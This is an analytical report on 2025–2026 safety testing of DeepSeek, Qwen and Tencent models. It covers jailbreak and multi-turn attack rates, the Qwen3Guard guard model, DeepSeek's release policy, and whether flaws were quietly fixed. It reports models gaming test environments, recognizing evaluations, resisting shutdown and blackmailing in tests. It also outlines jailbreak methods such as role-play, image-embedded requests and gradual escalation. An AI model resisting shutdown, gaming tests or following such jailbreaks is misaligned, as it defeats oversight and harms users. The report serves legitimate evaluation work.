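The audit did find that V4 Pro tended to search for answers or exploit weaknesses in the test environment instead of solving problems the normal way. Few cases were outright shortcuts, but Concordia thought the tendency deserved continued attention. If it inflated any capability scores, V4 Pro is further behind the best models than the report suggests, and the main finding still holds. Refusals that the audit missed would be a bigger problem, because they would hide dangerous abilities.

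Evaluation awareness affected some of the most widely quoted results. V4 Pro frequently recognized that it was being tested on two benchmarks, Agentic-Misalignment and Shutdown-Resistance, and Concordia advised care in interpreting both. The 40% and 12% figures therefore can't be taken as estimates of how often V4 Pro would resist shutdown in actual use. They may be too low if the model behaved better because it recognized the test, or too high if it treated an obviously artificial shutdown as a puzzle to solve.

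### Is paying for a test an acknowledgement?

DeepSeek did not say that its models had a weakness, so commissioning the assessment was not strictly an acknowledgement. It arguably amounted to one in practice, because the company paid for a public document that it could not edit, about the kind of problems outsiders had been reporting since January 2025. DeepSeek would have had little reason to take that risk if it had thought those reports baseless or purely political.

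But DeepSeek may have had other reasons. The assessment and DeepSeek's later policy both have "systemic risk" in their titles, a term that the EU's AI Act applies to the most capable general-purpose models, so DeepSeek may have wanted something to show European customers or regulators. It also chose which version Concordia would test, and may have expected good results, since the August model was much safer than the April one. Choosing the version gave DeepSeek an advantage even with an agreement not to block the findings.

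The most obvious objection to the evaluation is that DeepSeek paid for it. The fee was fixed in advance, so Concordia could not earn more by finding fewer problems. But Concordia sells advice on AI safety and may lose clients if it embarrasses them. Its commercial incentive is therefore to understate risks, the opposite of the security firms' incentive. Still, the report shows little sign of leniency. Concordia wrote that V4 Pro breaks safety rules much more often without guardrails, and it published the 40% shutdown figure behind some of the least flattering coverage.

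DeepSeek also chose a tester from its own country, Concordia, which answers to the same government. This would be a serious problem for a test of censorship or Party narratives, where an honest result could be awkward for a Chinese organization to publish, but it is a weaker objection to jailbreak tests. The Chinese researchers who tested R1 in 2025 reported getting past its safeguards in most attempts. FAR.AI, an American group, had reached a similar view of V4 Pro's safeguards, and anyone who doubts Concordia's results can download the weights and repeat much of the work. The European AI Office also selected Concordia as one of 20 organizations for a workshop on the qualifications and independence of outside evaluators. This is some recognition of its expertise, but not an accreditation.

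The assessment's scope is a better reason for doubt than who carried it out. Neither Concordia's five areas nor its key findings include Party narratives, the insecure code that CrowdStrike found, or agent hijacking, which CAISI tested in 2025. The assessment therefore addresses the complaint about jailbreaks but not the other main Western findings about DeepSeek's models.

DeepSeek's silence counts against it more than the money does. Stan reports that the company did not respond when the *South China Morning Post* asked about the assessment. A single sentence accepting the findings, or disputing some of them, would have settled whether this was an acknowledgement. Readers have Concordia's account of what is wrong with V4 Pro but don't know which parts DeepSeek agrees with.

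The assessment's date also limits its value. The assessment appeared more than three months after DeepSeek released the model, too late to influence the decision to release it. It also can't be read as a reply to Fangcun. It was published four weeks after Fangcun's results, but at 84 pages it was very likely under way before them.

### How Tencent tested Hy4

Tencent, the Chinese company behind the messaging app WeChat, brought in outside testers earlier in the process. According to Stan, it worked with two safety firms, Alice and Fangcun, to test its Hy4 model before release.

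| | DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Tencent Hy4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester | Concordia | Fangcun | Alice and Fangcun |
| Developer's part | Commissioned and paid for the test | None | Worked with the testers |
| Timing | Published over three months after release | Published 11 days after release | Carried out before release |

Tencent's timing was better than DeepSeek's, because only a test before release lets a developer delay or change an open-weight model before others have copies. But DeepSeek's arrangement has the clearer public guarantee that the developer could not alter the findings, and the tester itself wrote a detailed report.

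When Tencent announced Hy4 on November 4, it also said it would release the weights and system cards within days (Tencent, 2026). A system card is a developer's account of how its model behaves, usually including safety test results. DeepSeek's V4 report had listed nothing of the kind in its contents.

Chang (2026) reports in *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety* that Tencent had also limited the cybersecurity material in Hy4's training data to reduce the risk of misuse. OpenAI took a similar approach with gpt-oss. People who defend computer networks need the same knowledge, so they may find the model less useful.

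Fangcun's part in both companies' tests raises a question about its independence, even if it took no money from DeepSeek. It published critical results about DeepSeek by October 28, and Tencent launched Hy4 a week later, so Fangcun was probably working with Tencent, a DeepSeek competitor, at about the same time. Nothing suggests that this affected the results, which included praise for V4.1 Flash. Concordia's shutdown figure is also almost the same as Fangcun's.

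### The policy of December 3

DeepSeek finally put its position in writing on December 3, in a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risk. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) gives the fullest account in English. DeepSeek says it will keep publishing open weights but will approve a model for download separately from approving it for its own service.

The policy covers the same risks as Concordia's assessment but merges biology and chemistry into one area. Like the assessment, it omits agent hijacking. In each area, DeepSeek compares a new model with the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed ones, and assigns the new model to one of three tiers.

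| Tier | Dangerous capability in a given area | Conditions for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Extra risk analysis, measures to reduce the risk and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | Committee approval and a documented margin of safety below the company's "red lines" |

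Before publishing any model, DeepSeek will also test it without the guardrails of its own service. This is the closest it came in 2026 to conceding the Western testers' point. CAISI tested DeepSeek's models without a filter in 2025, and DeepSeek has adopted the same practice for much the same reason. The company had only advised people who run the weights to build their own filter in the *Nature* supplement, but the new policy makes DeepSeek responsible for checking what happens if they don't.

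The ethics committee must have at least seven members. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* reports that they will come from DeepSeek's teams, including management, security, law and product, and that the committee may invite outside experts if needed. DeepSeek also requires the teams that evaluate safety to be independent of those that manage releases. This independence should help, but a committee of employees will find it harder than an outsider would to hold back a model the company has spent heavily on.

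The tiers depend on how capable a model is compared with its rivals, and much less on how easily someone can jailbreak it. Concordia's results would put V4 Pro in the lowest tier in every area, because its dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open-weight models. DeepSeek could have released it after an ordinary assessment, even though it lost 40 to 65 points under attack. There is a good argument for this approach, since refusals can't stop a determined criminal who has the weights, and such a person gains little from a model weaker than one already available.

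The weakness of the argument is that the standard loosens whenever a competitor publishes a more dangerous model. DeepSeek can then publish one almost as dangerous under its easiest rules, and nobody has to decide whether the new level of danger is acceptable. If several developers adopted the same rule, each could use the others' models to justify its own. An absolute limit would avoid this, and DeepSeek does have red lines, for which it refers to a framework written by Concordia and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. But it requires an analysis against them only in the upper two tiers, and ChinaTechNews notes that it relies on expert judgment instead of fixed numerical limits.

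The reference to Concordia's framework also shows that DeepSeek's relationship with Concordia goes beyond a single test, since DeepSeek is using risk categories that its paid assessor helped to write. That may reflect how few organizations in China do this work, but it is a reason for a different organization to do the next assessment.

Outsiders will be able to check only part of the policy. DeepSeek promises that the model card for each future release will state which risks it evaluated and why it decided to publish. It does not promise to release its full safety margin analysis for top-tier models, where the public would have most reason to want it. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, doubts whether companies will keep such voluntary promises once safety conflicts with commercial interests.

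## Qwen: what was tested and how Alibaba responded

Western testers have paid much less attention to Alibaba's Qwen models than to DeepSeek's, even though Qwen is widely used. When Alibaba introduced Qwen3 in 2025, it reported more than 300 million downloads of Qwen models and over 100,000 models that other developers had built from them. Those figures appear in the *Alibaba Transparency Report*, in which Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) reviews what the company discloses.

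The results for Qwen are more mixed than those for R1. Some Qwen models resisted attacks well and others refused almost nothing. Alibaba published very little safety information with Qwen3, but in September 2025 it released Qwen3Guard, a free model that checks other models' inputs and outputs.

### The first tests

KELA turned to Qwen2.5-VL two days after publishing its results on R1. Alibaba had announced the model, which reads images as well as text, on January 27, 2025. KELA's *Alibaba’s Qwen 2.5-VL Model is Also Vulnerable to Prompt Attacks* (2025) reports that a role-playing jailbreak from 2023, once widely used against ChatGPT, got the model to explain how to make an incendiary weapon. Other requests produced templates for fraudulent emails and information on building malware that steals data.

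KELA's testers also gave the model an image containing a written request for ransomware, and it answered with a step-by-step guide. A filter that reads only typed text would miss such a request.

KELA called the model "highly susceptible" to attack. Its examples show that an old jailbreak could still work on a new Qwen model, but KELA gave no success rate and tested no Western model for comparison.

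Two other security vendors tested Qwen more systematically. Protect AI's *Qwen2.5-Max Vulnerability Assessment* (2025) used a library of prepared attacks and an automated attacker, and found Qwen2.5-Max more secure than DeepSeek-V3. Qwen2.5-Max is a closed model that Alibaba sells through its cloud service, so this result may not apply to Qwen's downloadable models. Promptfoo's *Qwen 2.5 72B Security Report* covers an open-weight model, which passed an average of 48.1% of tests across 39 categories. Promptfoo found no critical vulnerabilities but listed jailbreaks as a high-severity concern.

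Qwen also did better in DeepSeek's own tests. Under jailbreak attacks, the same 72B model gave unsafe answers about a third as often as unfiltered R1. DeepSeek had no reason to favor a competitor, so this is fairly good evidence that Qwen was the safer of the two in early 2025.

### One message or several

Cisco's November 2025 study of eight open-weight models, *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, is the most detailed Western test of Qwen. The researchers first sent each model 1,024 single messages drawn at random from their own collection of attacks. They then used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to pursue 96 malicious goals in longer conversations, typically of five to ten turns, in which it adjusted each message to the tested model's last reply. The table gives the attack success rates.

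| Model | Developer | Single message | Several messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large-2 | Mistral | 21.97% | 92.78% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | 16.70% | 87.02% |
| Qwen3-32B | Alibaba | 12.70% | 86.18% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | DeepSeek | 18.07% | 79.65% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 6.35% | 54.20% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Z.ai | 7.42% | 48.36% |
| gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI | 6.35% | 39.66% |
| Gemma 3 1B | Google | 15.33% | 25.86% |

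Qwen3-32B was slightly better than average at resisting single-message attacks but third worst against attacks spread over several messages. It did better than DeepSeek V3.1 on the first measure and worse on the second.

Cisco emphasized that Qwen had the largest gap between the two columns, 73 points. The gap is a poor measure of safety, because it shrinks when a model fails more often on single messages. Mistral's model did worse than Qwen in both columns and still had a smaller gap. Qwen's result in the second column is more worrying. Attackers used five strategies, such as escalating gradually or splitting a request into harmless-looking parts, and each worked on Qwen between 82% and 89% of the time, so Alibaba could not have solved the problem by blocking only one of them.

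The ranking is less certain than it looks. GPT-3.5 Turbo also judged whether the attacks had succeeded, and Cisco warned that its results may include false positives and false negatives. The paper reports 499 conversations "across all models." If that is the total, each model had only about 62, and the 6.5-point difference between Qwen and DeepSeek could easily be due to chance, but if each model had 499, chance is probably not the explanation.

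Cisco suggested that Alibaba trains Qwen to be broadly helpful, and that attackers exploit this by presenting a request as research or fiction. The study didn't test this explanation. The weakness isn't unique to Chinese or open models. Qwen3-32B's rate falls within the range that Cisco later found for closed Western models, 7.9% to 88.3% according to SiliconANGLE (2026), though near the worse end.

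Qwen has done better in other comparisons. *MOCHA* (2025), an academic benchmark of malicious coding requests, found that Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and Amazon's closed Nova Pro were the most resistant models across all its categories.

In 2026 the research group Neo Research tried a three-year-old jailbreak on several Chinese models. It worked on DeepSeek V4 Pro but not on Qwen3.6-Max, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. A single old jailbreak is a very easy test, so it is surprising that V4 Pro failed it.

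### Eight sizes of the same model

Qwen is a family of models that can differ more from each other than from rival models. In May 2026, F5, an American company that sells security products, tested eight sizes of Qwen3.5 on its CASI index, where a higher score means more resistance to common jailbreaks and prompt injection. The May scores below come from F5's *The Small Model Cliff* (2026), and a later article by F5 Labs gives four scores from July.

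| Size (billions of parameters) | May 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.44 | – |
| 2 | 1.28 | – |
| 4 | 80.00 | 58 |
| 9 | 81.83 | – |
| 27 | 88.06 | 53 |
| 35 | 86.68 | – |
| 122 | 91.03 | 31 |
| 397 | 92.37 | 81.13 |

The two smallest models refused almost nothing. The score rose by nearly 79 points between 2 and 4 billion parameters, and only slowly at larger sizes. In May, the three best Qwen models outscored most of the closed models that F5 tests.

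F5 did not establish what causes the jump. Very small models may be unable to learn when to refuse, or Alibaba may have given them less safety training. Two other results suggest that size alone doesn't explain the jump. Google's Gemma 3, with 1 billion parameters, resisted about 85% of Cisco's single-message attacks, though the tests differ. The 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each word, yet scored 86.68. Training seems the more likely explanation, but nobody has tested it directly.

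The small models can do less harm because they contain less knowledge, and F5 gave both very low marks for capability. But it judged the 2B model useful for summarizing and searching documents, and VentureBeat reports that Alibaba intended both models for devices where battery life matters. F5 is particularly worried that developers also use small models to sort requests before a larger model answers them. If a developer relied on the small model to stop harmful requests, it would let everything through.

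The July scores make the pattern among the larger models look much less reliable. The 122B model lost 60 points in two months and fell below the 4B model. Published weights don't change, so the cause was probably a change in F5's attacks or in how it ran the models. F5 adds attacks over time, including a new one in May. Also in July, the 122B model scored 89.81 on a separate F5 test of resistance to sustained attacks on agents, which put it in the top ten. A company checking whether the model is secure could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on which F5 test it used.

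### What the US government tested

CAISI's September 2025 evaluation covered only DeepSeek's models, and the Chinese models in its GLM-5.2 assessment came from Z.ai and DeepSeek. CAISI's December 2025 report on Kimi K2 Thinking has a chart of how often models agree with Chinese Communist Party talking points. The chart includes Qwen3-Next-80B in four languages, but the text gives no figure for it. CAISI called DeepSeek's R1-0528 the most censored Chinese model it had tested, which implies that Qwen3-Next was less censored overall.

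These reports contain no hijacking or jailbreak rate for Qwen. This is a serious gap because hijacking was the strongest part of the government's case against DeepSeek, and many companies build agents on Qwen's weights. China's official testers looked at Qwen more closely. Nine of the 15 models in a July 2025 evaluation were Alibaba's, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

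It isn't clear why Qwen drew less political reaction than DeepSeek. The test results don't explain it well, because Cisco's attacks over several messages worked on Qwen3-32B at least as often as on DeepSeek V3.1. The White House plan behind CAISI's work called for evaluations of Chinese frontier models in general, so it doesn't explain the choice of DeepSeek either. Timing may be the reason, though that is only a guess. KELA published its Qwen results the week DeepSeek suddenly became popular, and presented them as a follow-up to its work on R1.

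### Safety in Alibaba's own reports

Alibaba's main technical document for Qwen3 is the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025). Cisco wrote that the report does not acknowledge safety or security at all, which is nearly right. In a passage that Stanford CRFM quotes, Alibaba says it labeled more than 30 trillion tokens of training text for qualities such as educational value, subject and safety, so that it could filter the data better. But Alibaba does not include refusing harmful requests among the skills it names as targets of later training, which are following instructions, keeping to a format, matching users' preferences, using tools and handling specialized tasks.

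Stanford CRFM looked for safety information in the technical report and on Qwen's Hugging Face and GitHub pages. It found no list of the risks Alibaba had considered, no measurements of those risks, no description of measures to reduce them, no names of outside evaluators and no bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Alibaba did report the model's abilities on dozens of benchmarks.

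These findings cover only what Alibaba disclosed about its work. Stanford CRFM would have given Alibaba credit for stating that it had hired no outside evaluators. Qwen3-32B refused most of Cisco's single-message attacks, so Alibaba presumably did some safety training that it didn't describe.

Neither KELA nor Cisco mentions sharing its results with Alibaba, so it would be unfair to call Alibaba silent. Alibaba has denied helping the Chinese military, but those denials were not responses to any test of its models.

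### How Qwen3Guard works

Qwen3Guard is a separate model that serves as a guardrail. Alibaba offers it in three sizes, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, under a license that allows commercial use. It sorts users' requests and other models' answers, in 119 languages and dialects, into categories such as violence, self-harm and copyright violation. Requests can also be classified as jailbreak attempts.

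Most guard models label text as safe or unsafe. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a guard model with a third label, "controversial", for text that some operators would allow and others would not. The model treats controversial text as unsafe in strict mode and as safe in loose mode.

To find controversial examples, the researchers split their training data in half. They trained two guard models on each half, one that tended to label text unsafe and one that tended to label it safe, then used both to label the other half. They marked text as controversial where the two labels differed.

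Qwen3Guard comes in two versions. The "generative" version reads a whole request or answer and then writes its verdict. The "stream" version checks each token of an answer as the main model writes it, so an operator can stop the answer partway through. It flags the answer only after two suspicious tokens in a row, which prevents some false alarms.

To train the stream version, the researchers needed to know where in an answer the harm begins. They cut unsafe answers short at each token and had several models continue from there. They marked a token as the starting point if at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial and a separate AI judge also rated the text up to that point as unsafe. About 86% of the time in tests on ordinary answers, the guard's first alarm fell in the sentence that human labelers had picked. It was less accurate on the looser text that models write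 while reasoning.

### How well the guard performs

Zhao and colleagues report accuracy as an F1 score, which combines precision (P, the share of flagged texts that are really harmful) with recall (R, the share of harmful texts that the guard flags):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

They report that the 8B guard beats all its rivals on average in English, but for each benchmark they counted whichever mode did better, strict or loose. In the table below, the second and third rows each give the average of the published scores for a single mode.

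| Guard | Requests | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, better mode on each benchmark | 90.0 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, always strict | 86.2 | 83.6 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, always loose | 86.3 | 82.4 |
| Best rival | 87.0 | 79.9 |

With one mode throughout, Qwen3Guard falls slightly behind its best rival, PolyGuard, at judging requests but keeps its lead at judging answers. An operator gets the 90.0 score only by choosing the right mode every time. There is still a case for the researchers' method, since benchmarks differ in strictness and an operator can choose the mode that suits its own policy.

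The guard's largest lead is on politically sensitive material in Chinese, where the 8B version scored about 90 on answers and no rival reached 50. Alibaba wrote that test and has not released it with the others, so the lead mostly reflects how well the guard learned Alibaba's policy. That policy defines politically sensitive material as demonstrable falsehoods about governments, history or public figures. A Western operator might still want to review what the guard flags as politically sensitive, which is easy because each warning includes a category.

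The report is also the closest Alibaba came to acknowledging weak refusals. To show what the guard could do, the researchers gave Qwen3-4B, a small model already released to the public, 2,000 harmful requests from the public WildJailbreak collection. They then tried two remedies. In one, the stream guard interrupted unsafe answers and the model tried again. In the other, the researchers retrained the model with the guard's verdicts as part of the reward. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of answers that a larger Qwen model judged safe, and the second is the share that WildGuard, another developer's guard model, judged safe.

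| Version of Qwen3-4B | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 47.5% / 64.7% | 43.8% / 59.0% |
| With the stream guard | 85.7% / 95.7% | 72.0% / 88.9% |
| Retrained | 86.5% / 98.1% | 83.4% / 97.4% |

By Alibaba's own figures, the released model gave unsafe answers to between a third and just over half of these requests. Zhao and colleagues thus acknowledge a weakness in one small model, though they present the result only as a baseline. They cite no outside test of Qwen's refusals, and they explain the need for guards by the growing power of language models in general. They do not mention KELA, Protect AI or Promptfoo, and Cisco's study came out later.

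### Is a separate guard an answer to weak refusals?

A separate guard is a fairly good solution for a company that runs a chatbot. The company decides what its customers may ask, and a guard with adjustable strictness suits that better than refusals fixed in the model's weights. The company can also replace the guard without changing the main model. Alibaba did more here than DeepSeek, which left developers to build their own filter. Supplying a guard is also consistent with Cisco's recommendation to use outside guardrails with every open-weight model.

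Qwen3Guard protects only people who install it. Anyone who downloads a Qwen model to misuse it will leave the guard out, and so will many developers who don't know it exists or don't want to pay for the extra computing. Users can also remove refusals trained into a model's weights, but that takes effort, whereas the models run without Qwen3Guard by default.

Qwen3Guard is least practical for the small models that most need it. Its smallest version has 0.6 billion parameters, so adding it to the 0.8B Qwen3.5 on a phone would increase the number of parameters by three-quarters. F5 found no measurable safety behavior in either of the two small Qwen3.5 models, which came out after Qwen3Guard.

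Zhao and colleagues concede that the guard is "not a complete solution" and that skilled attackers may get past it. They report no tests against attacks that escalate over several messages, like Cisco's, or against agent hijacking. Even with the guard in place, more than a quarter of Qwen3-4B's answers were unsafe under the stricter grader when reasoning was on.

The strongest objection comes from the retraining experiment, which made Qwen3-4B at least as safe as the guard did, and clearly safer with reasoning on. Any copy of the retrained weights includes that improvement. When the researchers rewarded only safety, the model refused over 95% of requests, but when they also rewarded helpfulness and penalized refusals, it refused about 5% or 6% and gave safe, useful answers to most of the rest.

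With reasoning on, retraining lowered the model's score from 55.9 to 51.2 on a set of hard science questions and from 65.6 to 63.5 on a mathematics contest, but raised it on a test of general helpfulness. A developer competing on benchmark scores might not want to lose those points in its main release. Still, Alibaba had a method that made a released model much safer with only a small loss in performance, so it has less excuse for leaving that work to its users.

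## Whether problems were fixed without announcement

Neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba seems to have announced a fix for any jailbreak that a Western tester reported. Either company could have made fixes without saying so, and two testers did find in the autumn of 2026 that DeepSeek's newest models were safer than earlier ones. But it takes more to show an unannounced fix than to show an improvement. Someone has to establish that:

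1. a tester reported a particular flaw;
2. a later version does not have it;
3. the developer made the change after the report;
4. no other explanation fits better.

DeepSeek's fix for the exposed database that Wiz reported meets these conditions. No comparable evidence exists for any change to a DeepSeek or Qwen model.

### DeepSeek's versions side by side

Most of the apparent improvement in Cisco's results for DeepSeek models probably comes from a change of method. Cisco's attack succeeded against R1 100% of the time in January 2025, while its single-message attacks succeeded against V3.1 only 18% of the time that November. But in January a program searched for a wording that worked on each request, and in November Cisco drew its messages from a fixed collection. CAISI tested R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 together and called R1-0528 the most secure, although it still answered 94% of malicious requests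 when a jailbreak was used, so V3.1 presumably did no better than that.

The comparisons below each come from a single tester's evaluation.

| Tester | Earlier version | Later version | Was the later version safer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | R1 (January 2025) | R1-0528 (May 2025) | Yes, but it was still very easy to jailbreak |
| CAISI | R1-0528 (May 2025) | V3.1 (August 2025) | No |
| Concordia AI | V4 Pro preview (April 2026) | V4 Pro 0813 (August 2026) | Yes, substantially |
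| Fangcun | Earlier V4 models | V4.1 Flash (October 2026) | Yes, in several tests |

R1-0528 still had the reported flaw, complying with 94% of malicious requests in CAISI's test. DeepSeek released it four months after the first security reports, so it could have included an unannounced fix. But even if the original R1 would have complied with every request, the update lowered the rate by only six percentage points.

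DeepSeek's August model, V3.1, lost the May model's gain, which makes a deliberate fix look even less likely. If DeepSeek had been addressing the testers' complaints, V3.1 should have kept whatever the May model had gained. The gain was probably a side effect of retraining that disappeared when DeepSeek next retrained.

The 2026 improvements are larger, but they concern behaviors such as blackmail and persuasion on harmful topics, not the flaws that Western testers had reported. Concordia tested only one of the main Western complaints of 2025, vulnerability to jailbreaks, and its key findings include no April figure for comparison.

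Nobody seems to have compared the 2025 models with the 2026 ones. When CAISI tested the security of DeepSeek V4 in July 2026, it compared the model with other companies' models but not with any earlier DeepSeek model, so it is unclear whether V4 was harder to hijack or jailbreak than R1-0528.

The best evidence against a quiet fix is that Neo Research's three-year-old jailbreak worked on V4 Pro, as The Next Web reported in June 2026. KELA and HiddenLayer had warned in January 2025 that jailbreaks from about the same period worked on R1, so DeepSeek had well over a year to train its models against well-known old jailbreaks. KELA and HiddenLayer may not have used the same jailbreak as Neo Research, and the August version of V4 Pro may resist it.

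The evidence on Qwen is thinner. KELA, Protect AI and Promptfoo tested Qwen2.5 models, Cisco tested Qwen3 and F5 tested Qwen3.5, each with its own method. The old jailbreak that worked on V4 Pro failed on Qwen3.6-Max, while a different one, from 2023, had worked on Qwen2.5-VL. This is consistent with a fix, but it would also be expected from two different jailbreaks tried on two quite different models. F5's scores for Qwen3.5 shifted across repeated tests, so even results from a single firm can mislead.

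An outsider could settle much of this by running the January 2025 attacks on each set of DeepSeek weights, old and new, with no filter. Cisco spent less than $50 on its original assessment.

### Other reasons the models might have become safer

If DeepSeek's models did become safer in 2026, Western test results are only one possible reason. Several of its competitors took steps on safety around the same time.

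*The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) lists steps other Chinese developers had taken in the weeks before its publication. Tencent published an 81-page system card for Hy4 that included outside evaluations. Moonshot AI reduced the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Z.ai reviewed the security of GLM 5.3 before releasing its weights in stages. Alibaba added guardrails to its latest flagship model and kept a more powerful version closed.

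Five companies became more cautious within a few weeks, so they probably had some reasons in common. Western testers had published far more about DeepSeek than about Tencent, yet Tencent went at least as far, which complaints about DeepSeek's jailbreak rates can't easily explain. Thorbecke attributes the pressure partly to debates abroad about AI's threat to humanity and increasingly to developments within China, including plans for a law covering the whole life cycle of AI.

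The dates rule out some explanations for the improvement in V4 Pro, which DeepSeek released in its final form on August 13, 2026.

| Possible cause | When | Could it explain the August improvement? |
|---|---|---|
| EU duties for models with systemic risk | From August 2025 | Yes |
| 2026 safety tests by CAICT, a Chinese state research institute | June and July 2026 | Only if DeepSeek took part and acted quickly |
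| A state-led Chinese safety benchmark | Under construction in July 2026 | Unlikely |
| China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | September 2026 | Only if DeepSeek knew what was coming |
| DeepSeek's $12 billion fundraising | Reported in October 2026 | Only if DeepSeek was preparing for it |

The new Chinese framework adds loss of control to the government's list of risks, so it matches what Concordia tested in November more closely than it matches changes DeepSeek made by August. The planned law is also a weak explanation for the August model, because in December Thorbecke described its announcement as recent.

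Older Chinese rules may have had more effect. After the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference, Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* observed that leading Chinese labs generally treat safety as a compliance obligation rather than a research priority of their own. It added that regulators still focus mainly on information security and content control. A lab that did only what these regulators wanted would have good reason to train its models to refuse politically sensitive questions, but less reason to protect an email agent from hijacking.

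That might help explain why CAISI called R1-0528 both DeepSeek's most secure model and the most censored Chinese model it had tested. If DeepSeek trained it to refuse more political questions, it may also have become more cautious about other requests. Nobody has tested this, and any effect on jailbreaks would have been small.

The EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, including with adversarial tests. If V4 Pro falls into that class, DeepSeek had a legal reason to look for jailbreaks whether or not Cisco or CAISI had reported any. European law may also help explain why DeepSeek commissioned the outside assessment.

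DeepSeek also had commercial reasons to look safe. Peng (2026) wrote in *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* that the company was raising at least $12 billion with Tencent's backing, which would be one of the largest private investments in any AI company. Investors putting in that much would probably ask about safety, as would businesses considering building products on V4. Western testers may still have had some influence, because some of those investors and customers may have read their reports. If a high jailbreak rate lost DeepSeek a sale, the company could make the model safer without ever replying to the tester.

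### China's own tests

DeepSeek and Alibaba also had critics in China. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under China's industry ministry, launched a safety benchmark in April 2024. In July 2025 the institute published an evaluation of 15 models: nine of Alibaba's Qwen models, four of Z.ai's GLM models and two from DeepSeek. ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, describes the tests as assessments of coding safety.

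| CAICT's rating | Number of models |
|---|---|
| Controllable risk | 1 |
| Low risk | 3 |
| Medium risk | 9 |
| High risk | 2 |

CAICT did not say which model got which rating, but at least five of Alibaba's nine Qwen models must have been medium or high risk, because 11 of the 15 models were and only six came from DeepSeek or Z.ai. DeepSeek's ratings can't be worked out from the totals. Its two models could both have been among the safest or both high risk.

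The anonymity makes these results almost useless for detecting fixes. Even if CAICT tested the same companies again and found no high-risk models, outsiders could not tell whether a developer had improved an old model or replaced it. CAICT also reported that harmful output from one Chinese reasoning model tripled under attack, but it identified the model only as one released in 2025, which fits R1 and many other models.

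CAICT did name R1 in another test, which it ran with the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group. It found that 6% of the model's reasoning involved sensitive categories, and called this a new type of content risk. Researchers at Peking University found that an ordinary-looking question, or even random characters, could make R1 reason without stopping. HiddenLayer had reported the same kind of flaw in January 2025.

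This endless reasoning would be a good test case for an unannounced fix because two teams reported it independently, it is easy to recognize, and, unlike with song lyrics, people agree that it is a fault. ChinAI does not report whether any later DeepSeek model still has it.

Developers probably learned their own CAICT results, because the institute works with an industry alliance that gets companies to participate. For 2026 it invited companies to register, planned to test their models in June and July, and promised to issue certificates and publish the results. A company that wanted a certificate would have a reason to fix known problems before the tests. But an invited company can also leave out models it expects to do badly.

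No Chinese regulator seems to have forced the developers to address the problems. In an interview summarized by ChinAI, Zhang Linghan, a law professor at China University of Political Science and Law, said that China's rules for the most advanced models do not require regular red-teaming and depend mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and timely reports to the government.

Other domestic tests continued to find problems in 2026. In July, Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that the authorities had started building a benchmark to address data leaks and hallucinations, among other concerns. That month, a Chinese data company and Shanghai University of Finance and Economics published an evaluation of how safely models answer specialist science and technology questions. 新华网, the website of China's state news agency, reported in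 *大语言模型“安全体检”报告为AI治理提供参考* (2026) that some models still had several kinds of safety problem in certain contexts. By mid-2026, developers in China had therefore heard about weak safeguards from domestic institutions as well as foreign ones, which makes it harder to attribute any later improvement to the foreign evaluations.

### Whether the findings reached the developers

A company must know about a flaw to fix it, and having the test that revealed it helps. Wiz told DeepSeek about DeepSeek's exposed database before publishing its findings, the only clear case of coordinated disclosure among DeepSeek's Western testers. The firms that reported jailbreaks in January 2025 do not appear to have said whether they also notified DeepSeek before publishing.

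| Tester | Told the developer first? | What the developer had to work with |
|---|---|---|
| Wiz | Yes | The exact fault |
| KELA, HiddenLayer and Unit 42 | Not stated | Published examples, some using old public jailbreaks |
| Cisco, January 2025 | Not stated | HarmBench's public requests |
| CrowdStrike | Not stated | A description of the method |
| CAISI, 2025 | Not stated | The results and the public benchmarks, but not the private ones |
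| CAICT | Probably, through industry participation | Probably its own results |
| Concordia AI | DeepSeek commissioned the test | An 84-page report |

DeepSeek can't plausibly have missed the jailbreak findings. The press covered them widely, and DeepSeek's own tests for its *Nature* paper found much the same weakness. Chinese institutions were also following foreign research on jailbreaks. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* points out that a report by authors from CAICT, the industry alliance and two government ministries cites a jailbreak paper by researchers at CISPA, a German security research center. So weak disclosure is not much of an excuse for leaving the jailbreaks unfixed.

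Lack of access to the tests is a better excuse for poor results on hijacking. In its 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI kept its hijacking benchmark, HijackEval, private, along with its cyber and biology requests. DeepSeek could have found the public attacks that CAISI used, but not the ones tailored to each model. A developer reading the assessment could see that its model had done badly, but could not run the same test to find out why or whether a change had helped.

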